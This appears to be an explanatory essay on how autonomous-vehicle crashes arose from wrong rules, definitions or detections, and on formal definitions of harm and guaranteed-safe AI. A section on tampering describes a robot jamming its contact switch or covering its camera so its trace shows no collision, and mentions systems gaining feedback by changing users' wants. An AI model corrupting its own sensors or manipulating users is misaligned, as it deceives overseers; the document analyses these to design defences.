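After a serious crash, investigators and companies often publish much more than the short report that NHTSA requires. Some of these documents are detailed enough to show which rule a vehicle was following and which label it got wrong. The documents contain no evidence that Cruise, Uber or Waymo vehicles ran temporal-logic controllers. But each vehicle had rules for what to do in a given situation and software to identify that situation, so there can be errors in the rule, in how the situation is defined, and in how it is detected.

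### Cruise: the wrong kind of collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver crossed an intersection in San Francisco side by side. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 vehicles, explains that the response to a collision depended on its type: who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In some cases the car would stay where it was, and in many others it would pull over out of traffic. A simplified version of the rules for hitting a person might be

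G ((hit ∧ front) → (stay W released))

G ((hit ∧ side) → F pulled_over)

where *released* is true once somebody has allowed the car to move. The taxi had hit the woman with its front bumper, but the system recorded a side impact, so it pulled over.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why. Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a California regulator in partly redacted form. It covers three labels that the response depended on:

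- **What the car hit.** The system lost track of the woman several times after the Nissan hit her and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi did. This made no difference to the response, because the system treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian.
- **Where the impact was.** The system looked up where it had last tracked the object. Just before the impact, the laser sensors had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car. Exponent calls this the root cause of the second movement.
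- **Whether the car was already in the outermost lane.** It was, and so it met the location requirement for pulling over. But the stored map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the system looked for another place to stop.

On this account, the last two labels were detection errors, one from sensors and one from a map. If either had been right, the car might not have moved.

The taxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second. Its left-hand camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The taxi made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, because her body was obstructing a wheel and the system misidentified the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction. According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), an independent reading of the published investigations, the taxi might otherwise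 have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### Whether Cruise's rule was sound

Koopman criticises the response itself as well as the mistaken label. The taxi pulled over to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the industry document defining this term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal. A car stopped at the kerb with a person underneath can meet that condition. If people take the term to mean that the car is safe, they are making a definition error.

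Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. In the notation above, this would replace both rules with

G (hit → (stay W released))

The new rule depends only on the label *hit*, not on where the impact was. The system apparently had that label right, since it detected a collision and treated all objects other than vehicles as pedestrians. However, under this rule a car would block the road after even a light touch, and San Francisco had already complained about Cruise vehicles obstructing traffic and emergency crews.

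The wrong label explains why the car moved, but the rule made a person's safety depend on a label that was hard to get right. A person hit by the side of a car can also end up under its wheels, so even a correct *side* label would not establish that moving was safe. According to Dan Luu's notes on the investigation, Cruise's chief legal officer said the California regulator was mainly concerned that the car had not distinguished a person underneath it from another object.

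The repair does not show whether the label or the rule was at fault. Cruise updated its "collision detection subsystem" and says a car with the new software would have remained stationary. That subsystem both detected collisions and chose the response, so the update could have changed the label, the rule or both.

### Before the taxi hit her

Before the impact, the woman took 2.6 seconds to walk across the taxi's lane. The system tracked her correctly and predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. While she crossed, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed for the pedestrian's safety, and Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation. If it was a violation, the cause was the taxi's driving rule, because the system had labelled the situation correctly.

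She then stopped in the Nissan's lane. The system had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but compared each path only with the taxi's own route. It had no proposition such as "another vehicle is about to hit a pedestrian", so no rule could respond to such a situation.

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she had just landed in its lane. It sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so the taxi had about 2.1 seconds to react to that collision and begin braking in time. Exponent concludes that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. It also concludes that a reasonable human driver would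 probably not have avoided her.

NHTSA investigated whether Cruise vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) explains that the agency closed the case in January 2025 because the recall addressed behaviour after a collision and Cruise had gone out of business. The agency did not publish a finding on whether the cars had been cautious enough beforehand.

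### Uber: labels that erased the past

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. There was no crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to intervene in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the vehicle's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces how the system's labels changed:

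| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
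| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The system used an object's label to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the object's previous positions. Those positions would have shown that the object was moving steadily across the road, whichever label was right.

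The rule "do not drive into anything" needs a proposition such as "this object will be in the car's path", whether the object is a bicycle or a person. The system had made that proposition depend on the object's class, so an uncertain classification led to a wrong prediction about an object that the sensors had detected in good time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away and travelling at 44.8 mph. It could have stopped in that distance by braking at about 2.7 m/s², well below the system's limit of 7 m/s².

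It is less clear why the system never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the missing crosswalk and says that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This suggests a definition error, in which *pedestrian* meant a person at a crosswalk. But the record also supports a failure of detection. The NTSB says that the system could predict a path across the road for people away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, which suggests that the definition covered her.

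### Uber: a rule designed around false alarms

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system finally recognised that a collision was imminent. It still did not brake hard. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The system then followed these steps:

1. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning at this point.
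2. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, it braked up to those limits.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually.

The system reached the third step 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had correctly calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. The rule did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the force of the impact, so the error was in the rule rather than the label.

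How much difference that second made depends on which of Uber's limits would have applied. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would have reached the point of impact at roughly 18 mph. With the limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would have been going 30 to 35 mph. The earlier mistakes about her path mattered more, because they delayed braking until ordinary braking was no longer enough.

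Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay was meant to compensate for unreliable labels, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. She was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and it linked several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two operators to one.

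Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's previous positions when the object's label changed, and could brake to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Waymo: leaving before the bus was finished

US drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped while children get on or off. If *signal* is true while the bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out, the rule is roughly

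G (signal → stopped)

leaving aside the time a car needs to brake. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to stop and remain stopped for a bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated that 2,000 vehicles used the system in question. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo about the scope of the problem and any similar incidents.

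By then, school officials in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 cases since the school year began in August. Cameras on the buses recorded them, and nobody reported an injury, according to Good Morning America.

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's description of the defect, says that cars already "stopped or stopping" for a bus would set off again before it had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The cars had therefore begun to respond correctly, so a complete failure to recognise the bus cannot explain these cases. At least three explanations remain possible:

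- The formula could have contained an exception. In its description of the defect, Waymo mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. If such a feature made a car move out of a bus's way, two rules conflicted and every label could have been right.
- The condition for *signal* could have been badly chosen. Each flashing lamp is dark part of the time, so a condition such as "a red lamp is lit now" would become false between flashes.
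- The detector could have lost the lights or the stop arm, for instance behind another vehicle.

Any of these would make a car stop for a bus and then drive on too soon. The mention of priority vehicles makes the first more plausible but does not show that it caused every incident.

Waymo's recall over school bus violations covered 3,067 vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that it applied to software released from 20 August 2025 until the 5 November version. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, citing the filings, reports that Waymo had updated every car by 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

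The update did not end the problem. The Austin school district reported five more violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News. Some of the November cases may have involved cars that still had the old software, but the December case came after Waymo had updated the whole fleet. The NTSB is investigating an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 together with the earlier ones. It says it has yet to determine the probable cause and intends to recommend ways to prevent similar incidents.

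### Two later Waymo recalls

In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might enter flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road that detected a lane with possibly impassable water might slow down but not stop. Since the car had detected the water, the fault seems to lie in the rule for how it should respond, although somebody also has to decide how much water makes a lane impassable.

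A June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). A car could do this because it failed to recognise the zone or because it had no adequate rule for it.

### The cases by type of error

The table separates the failures within each case, since a single crash can involve several.

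| Case | Rule that applied | Proposition it needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, approaching the crosswalk | Slow down or take other care for a pedestrian | A pedestrian is in the crosswalk | Formula, if the car broke the law |
| Cruise, beside the Nissan | None for a collision between others | Another vehicle is about to hit a pedestrian | Formula: no rule and no proposition |
| Cruise, after the impact | Stay after a frontal impact, pull over after a side impact | The impact was at the front | Detection; Koopman's criticism also points to the formula |
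| Cruise, choosing where to stop | Stop in the outermost lane | The car is in the outermost lane | Detection, from a wrong map |
| Uber, naming the object | Predict a path according to the class | The object is a pedestrian | Definition or detection; not settled |
| Uber, predicting the path | Avoid objects in the car's way | The object will be in the car's way | Detection, because the software discarded earlier positions |
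| Uber, last 1.2 seconds | Wait one second, then brake hard only if that prevents the collision | Braking within the limits can prevent the collision | Formula |
| Uber, the operator | Watch the road and intervene | None in the software | Another cause: distraction and poor supervision |
| Waymo, school buses | Stay stopped while the bus is signalling | The bus is signalling | Not settled |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Stop before impassable water | The lane may be impassable | Formula, for the behaviour described |
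| Waymo, construction zones | Keep out of closed areas | The car is approaching a construction zone | Not settled |

These classifications are interpretations, because the investigators did not use these categories. The classifications also depend on which fix we consider. We can classify the Cruise dragging as a detection error because the car would have stayed still if it had located the impact correctly, but a more cautious rule would also have kept it still.

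The number of rows for each type of error is a poor guide to how common it is, because the table covers three companies and most of its rows come from two crashes that drew attention for their severity. Many wrong labels do no harm, and few of those lead to a public investigation. For its Cruise investigation, NHTSA had 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which only five involved a collision. The causes of the other 1,108 might be distributed differently. Cruise estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so even a large test fleet might never have revealed the fault.

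Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved. Manufacturers write their own recall reports. Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data. It says that it cannot guarantee the data's accuracy, although Cruise reports that its own internal analysis reached the same conclusions. The Uber crash has the strongest record because a public agency investigated it, but Uber supplied much of the data. Uber's system was experimental and dates from 2018, so its classifier's failures are a poor guide to how often current classifiers fail.

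## Whether harm can be an atomic proposition

Regulators defined "well clear" and "crash" in terms of distances, times, injuries and repair costs, although they ultimately want to prevent harm. A company could try to skip these intermediate conditions and give its delivery robot the rule G ¬*harm*. The robot's labelling function would then have to determine from each state whether *harm* is true. An ordinary description of the state may not contain enough information for this, because two people can end up in the same condition after the same action even though it harmed only one of them.

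### What a labeller has to know

Even with perfect sensors, a labeller needs different knowledge for different propositions.

| Proposition | What a labeller must know |
|---|---|
| The robot is within 0.5 m of a person | Their positions |
| The contact force exceeds 20 newtons | The force on the bumper |
| The pedestrian has right of way | Positions, signs and the local traffic law |
| The robot is on private land | Its position and the land register |
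| The pedestrian agreed to be filmed | What she understood and intended |
| The robot harmed the pedestrian | What is good or bad for her, and what would have happened otherwise |

The first two propositions concern physical quantities. Once somebody has chosen the number, two labellers with good instruments will agree.

Right of way and ownership depend on conventions. At an unmarked junction, a driver coming from the right has priority in Germany but not in Britain, so the same photograph can require different labels in the two countries. Builders can store the local rule with the map and then compute the label from positions.

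Consent and harm depend on people's interests and intentions. A pedestrian may say yes to filming because she misheard the question, or change her mind without showing it, so a recorded "yes" is only evidence of consent. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in AI agents, lists harms as varied as physical injury, financial loss, damaged reputations and opportunities that people miss because an agent did nothing.

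### Two deaths with the same record

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it.

Their model gives each patient three hidden traits, which are independent of each other. Half of the patients are robust, meaning that they would survive without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. For 1,000 patients, this gives:

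| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Patients who die | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 0 | 300 | 400 |

The two treatments have the same survival rate, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors prefer treatment 1 for this reason.

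Suppose Anna and Ben are both allergic, and both take treatment 2 and die. Anna was robust and would have lived without treatment, while Ben was not and would have died anyway. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 therefore harmed Anna but not Ben. No test detects robustness, so their medical records are identical. A labelling function that uses only these records must give both patients the same label, so it is wrong about one of them.

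### Two formal definitions

Both definitions below are counterfactual, which means that they compare what happened with what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Richens and colleagues compare the action a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here x is the situation beforehand, y is the actual outcome, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and the sum runs over its possible values y\*. Taking the maximum with zero prevents benefits in some cases from cancelling harms in others.

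Let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death. Someone who knew the hidden traits would calculate a harm of 1 for Anna and 0 for Ben. A doctor who has only their records would calculate 0.5 for each, because half of all allergic patients are robust. Since 20% of patients die after treatment 2, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, so its gain in survival over no treatment is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Treatment 1 has the same gain with no harm. A program that maximises U − λh, where h is harm and λ is the weight on it, will choose treatment 1 for any λ above zero.

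Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Under their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for the person than the default level.
- For some alternative action, choosing the actual action rather than the alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

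The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

Their test for causation lets an analyst hold some facts fixed while changing the action. The allergic reaction killed Ben before the disease could. If we hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill him and remove the treatment, he survives. So treatment 2 harmed Ben as well, provided the model separates the two causes of death and survival is the default. Beckers and colleagues reach the same kind of verdict about a man who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him.

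Richens and colleagues can also reach this verdict with a version of their definition that counts only chosen causal paths. They apply it to two stories with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, and Richens and colleagues argue that she did not in the second. To get both answers, they count only the direct effect of the theft but all the effects of the shot, a choice that the causal model does not determine.

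### Adding history or a causal model to the state

Temporal logic can already handle labels that depend on the past by giving the controller a memory, and sometimes this is enough. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, using tasks in which no single screen is harmful but the combination is. For example, one page might show that a user is allergic to nuts, another might list the ingredients of a sauce, and a third might prompt the agent to confirm the order. A labeller that stores all three pages has the facts it needs to judge whether the order is safe.

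Memory does not distinguish Anna from Ben, because their histories are the same too, but adding the hidden trait to the state would. Once somebody had chosen a definition and a default, *harm* would be true or false in each enlarged state, so it could logically be an atomic proposition. Finding out whether it is true is difficult, because nobody can observe what happens to the same patient both with and without a treatment.

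Even a perfect randomised trial may leave the answer open. A trial shows how many patients survive with and without the treatment, but not how many would die with it and survive without it. Call this last share H. It can't exceed the share who survive untreated or the share who die when treated:

H ≤ min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2

The upper limit is the same for both treatments, and the trial data are compatible with any value from 0 to 0.2. Richens and colleagues suggest using such limits when the causal model is unknown. Doing so is safe, but here it gives no reason to prefer the treatment that never kills anyone who would have lived.

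Data on which treatment patients would choose can sometimes narrow the range to one value. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) proves that if this value is above zero, the data also show, for each group of patients who would choose the same treatment, either that the treatment cannot harm them or that it cannot benefit them.

Richens and colleagues note that simulators avoid the problem because the random influences on an episode are known. An engineer can rerun the episode with the same random numbers and a different action. On a real street, the engineer would need a causal model and have to trust assumptions that no experiment can fully check.

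Where researchers accept such assumptions, the definition can change decisions. Richens and colleagues applied their definition to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using data from randomised trials to fit the model. In the model, a dose lower than the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The calculation assumes that each patient's response follows the same pattern at every dose, including zero.

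Penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than other deaths can replace a causal model only while the hidden traits stay the same. Richens and colleagues prove that, whenever a person's well-being depends on outcomes as well as on the choice of action, any objective based only on situations, actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment. The proof uses two environments that have identical outcome statistics but differ in which of two actions is more harmful. The objective ranks the actions the same way in both, so it is wrong in at least one. The theorem does not show how often such changes occur in practice.

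### Choosing the default

Even a complete causal model doesn't determine the default action. Suppose a patient receives no treatment and dies. If a passer-by with no duty of care decided not to treat her, the natural default is no treatment, and the passer-by caused no harm. If a doctor ignored guidelines that required treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1. Withholding it has an expected harm of 0.3, because 30% of patients would die without it and survive with it.

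Beckers and colleagues give an example in which custom sets the default. A customer considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is that the waiter gets one, so the customer harms him. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the same decision only fails to benefit him. The causal structure and the waiter's preferences can be the same in both cases. They regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows exactly what people disagree about, and they analyse disputes over euthanasia the same way.

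The two groups disagree about what kind of default to use. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is the action guidelines require, a doctor who follows the guidelines can never harm a patient, even one who dies of a rare allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison. To find out whether a drug is harmful in itself, they would compare it with no treatment, whatever the guidelines require.

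They object that comparing outcomes with a default level of well-being can miss a harm. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from his account, and Eve feels sorry for him and replaces it. If the default is that Bob has $1, he ends up at the default, so by this standard Alice did not harm him. They also object to considering every alternative action. By that standard treatment 1 is harmful too, because in their model 160 of the 200 patients who die after it would have survived with treatment 2.

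Whether an automated car strictly harmed its passenger can also depend on which alternatives are considered. In an example by Beckers and colleagues, a car detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds before it would hit it. The car swerves into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, who would have suffered worse injuries in the collision. The manufacturer considers two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and concludes that the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob adds a third option, in which the car alerts him and he steers round the vehicle. If he could have done so, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer had left this option out because it allows drivers 10 seconds to react.

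Changing the default from one decision to the next can produce contradictory advice. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three invented options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, 1/2 recover with side effects |
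| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects |

In one example, the possible outcomes for a patient, from worst to best, are death, resistance to strong antibiotics, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, recovery with side effects, and recovery without side effects. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients and benefit at least half. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new option benefits at least as many people as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment.

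Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average well-being instead, which always gives a consistent order. If the six outcomes score 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. But averaging also rates the two treatments in the earlier example as equal. Using a fixed default avoids the circle too, because each option then has a single expected harm. Someone still has to choose that default, and if the choice does not match what people mean by harm, no sensor can correct the resulting definition error.

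Later work has kept this requirement. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of people for whom one action turns out worse than another, even if the first is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause, using a formula that also compares each decision with a baseline.

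### Physical stand-ins and what they cost

Engineers can replace *harm* with a cautiously chosen condition that they can measure. A delivery robot, for example, might have to stay 0.5 metres away from people and never press on anything with more than 20 newtons of force. Sensors can check both conditions at every step, and a shield can enforce them.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same approach to software, to price the risks of an agent's actions. A contract lists the outside systems that matter, such as financial ledgers and databases. An action needs pricing if, compared with doing nothing, it would change one of these systems in a way the agent could not quickly and cheaply undo. The contract also fixes the safe alternative to each action in advance, so that the operator can't pick a convenient one after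 seeing the price.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves safety theorems for a system that makes predictions, and leaves the designer to specify which event counts as harmful. The system withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of that event too far above the odds if it were withheld. The theorems assume that withholding is the cautious choice. According to the paper, situations in which withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis.

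*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes a stricter principle, "if anything might be unsafe, don't let it happen". It counts an action as safe if the probability of damage multiplied by its severity is below a certified level, and it leaves society to define the measures.

These conditions can both miss harms and forbid help. A robot that parks on a ramp can strand a wheelchair user without touching anyone. The force limit would also prevent the robot from pushing a child out of the path of a car. And if the default is to do nothing, doing nothing never counts as harmful, even when the controller could have prevented a power cut.

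Richens and colleagues give a financial example of misplaced caution. Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can enlarge the investment up to twentyfold, cancel it and return her $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never makes the trade. It enlarges the investment if it is only slightly cautious and cancels it otherwise. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once its aversion to harm is high enough. Variation is easy to measure, but it does not separate losses the assistant causes from those Alice would have suffered anyway.

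### Changing the reading instead of the world

Even a well-chosen physical condition is still vulnerable to what researchers call tampering, in which an agent creates a new blind spot in the labeller. A robot can learn to keep *collision* out of its trace by avoiding people, or by pressing its bumper against a wall until the contact switch jams. The trace satisfies G ¬*collision* in both cases, so a reward based on the trace is the same. The car that reversed through a red light did not tamper, because it exploited a blind spot the labeller already had and left the labeller unchanged.

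If the robot can cover the camera, a proof about the trace gives no protection, as with the water tank's faulty gauge, and better classification does not help either. This applies to simple propositions about force and distance as much as to harm.

One possible answer again uses causal paths. Richens and colleagues discuss earlier work on systems that learn from users' feedback. Such a system can get better feedback by serving users better or by changing what they want, and its designers can count only the improvement that comes through better service. Similarly, the robot's designers could calculate each *collision* label as if the switch were still in its normal condition, so that the robot would gain nothing by jamming it.

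This requires a causal model of the sensor and a default condition for it. The designers must also allow legitimate changes, because wiping a dirty lens alters the camera's reading too. They could add a proposition *sensor_working* and have a shield forbid actions that might make it false, but labelling that proposition would require a second instrument that the robot can't reach.

### The dispute over general AI systems

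A delivery robot has a limited set of actions, so engineers can list many of the ways it could hurt someone. This is much harder for a general AI system that writes software, gives advice and controls machines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to give such systems quantitative safety guarantees. The proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
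- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society already sets high safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They think developers should have to show that their systems are safe if the risk is above some level.

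Max Tegmark makes a similar case in his talk *Provably Safe AI* and suggests banning artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds. To show that proofs about learned systems are possible, he describes a program that examined a trained network, extracted the algorithm it had learned as Python code, and proved that this code adds any two numbers correctly. Arithmetic completely defines correct addition, so the example is evidence that a property can be proved once it is specified, but it does not show that anyone can write down a property such as "harms nobody".

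Critics have attacked both the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would lack sufficiently accurate data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

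These objections would apply even if everyone agreed on what counts as harm. A commenter on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. To label a conversation as exploitation, somebody has to know what the person wanted beforehand and whether the system changed that by fair means. Another commenter there calls the claim that researchers will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible".

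Defenders have answered some of these points. Agustin Martinez Suñe objects to Dickson's description of the goal as a failure rate of zero, since a specification can instead limit the probability of a harmful outcome. That goal is more realistic, but the specification still has to define a harmful outcome. In a comment on Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro agrees with most of the specific criticisms but draws a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade and more mathematically sophisticated AI systems, so the slow past adoption of formal methods may be a poor guide to future adoption.

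*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats specification as an open research problem and calls for methods that capture what people intend without causing side effects, whether one person or several groups have a stake.

The largest practical test in these sources is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to show that a "gatekeeper" AI could work in a safety-critical domain, such as energy networks or clinical trials. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann describes specifications as probabilistic claims in temporal logic together with counterfactual queries. Her example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, which serves as a default like the one in the definition by Richens and colleagues.

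Ammann also explains that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine them carefully. The programme's planned research includes how people with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. This acknowledges the critics' point that somebody has to choose the specification, but does not yet provide a method.

Projects have so far produced preparatory work in physical domains. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped its planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, though existing first-round projects would continue to their scheduled end. The agency also moved £18 million from training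 specialised AI models to building general verification tools, and made cybersecurity its first area of application.

ARIA attributes these changes mainly to the rapid progress of AI, so they are not evidence that specifying harm proved impossible. But they do postpone the hardest test of whether harm can be specified, because a security property such as "this program never reads outside its own memory" concerns the state of a computer, where labels are comparatively easy to define and check.
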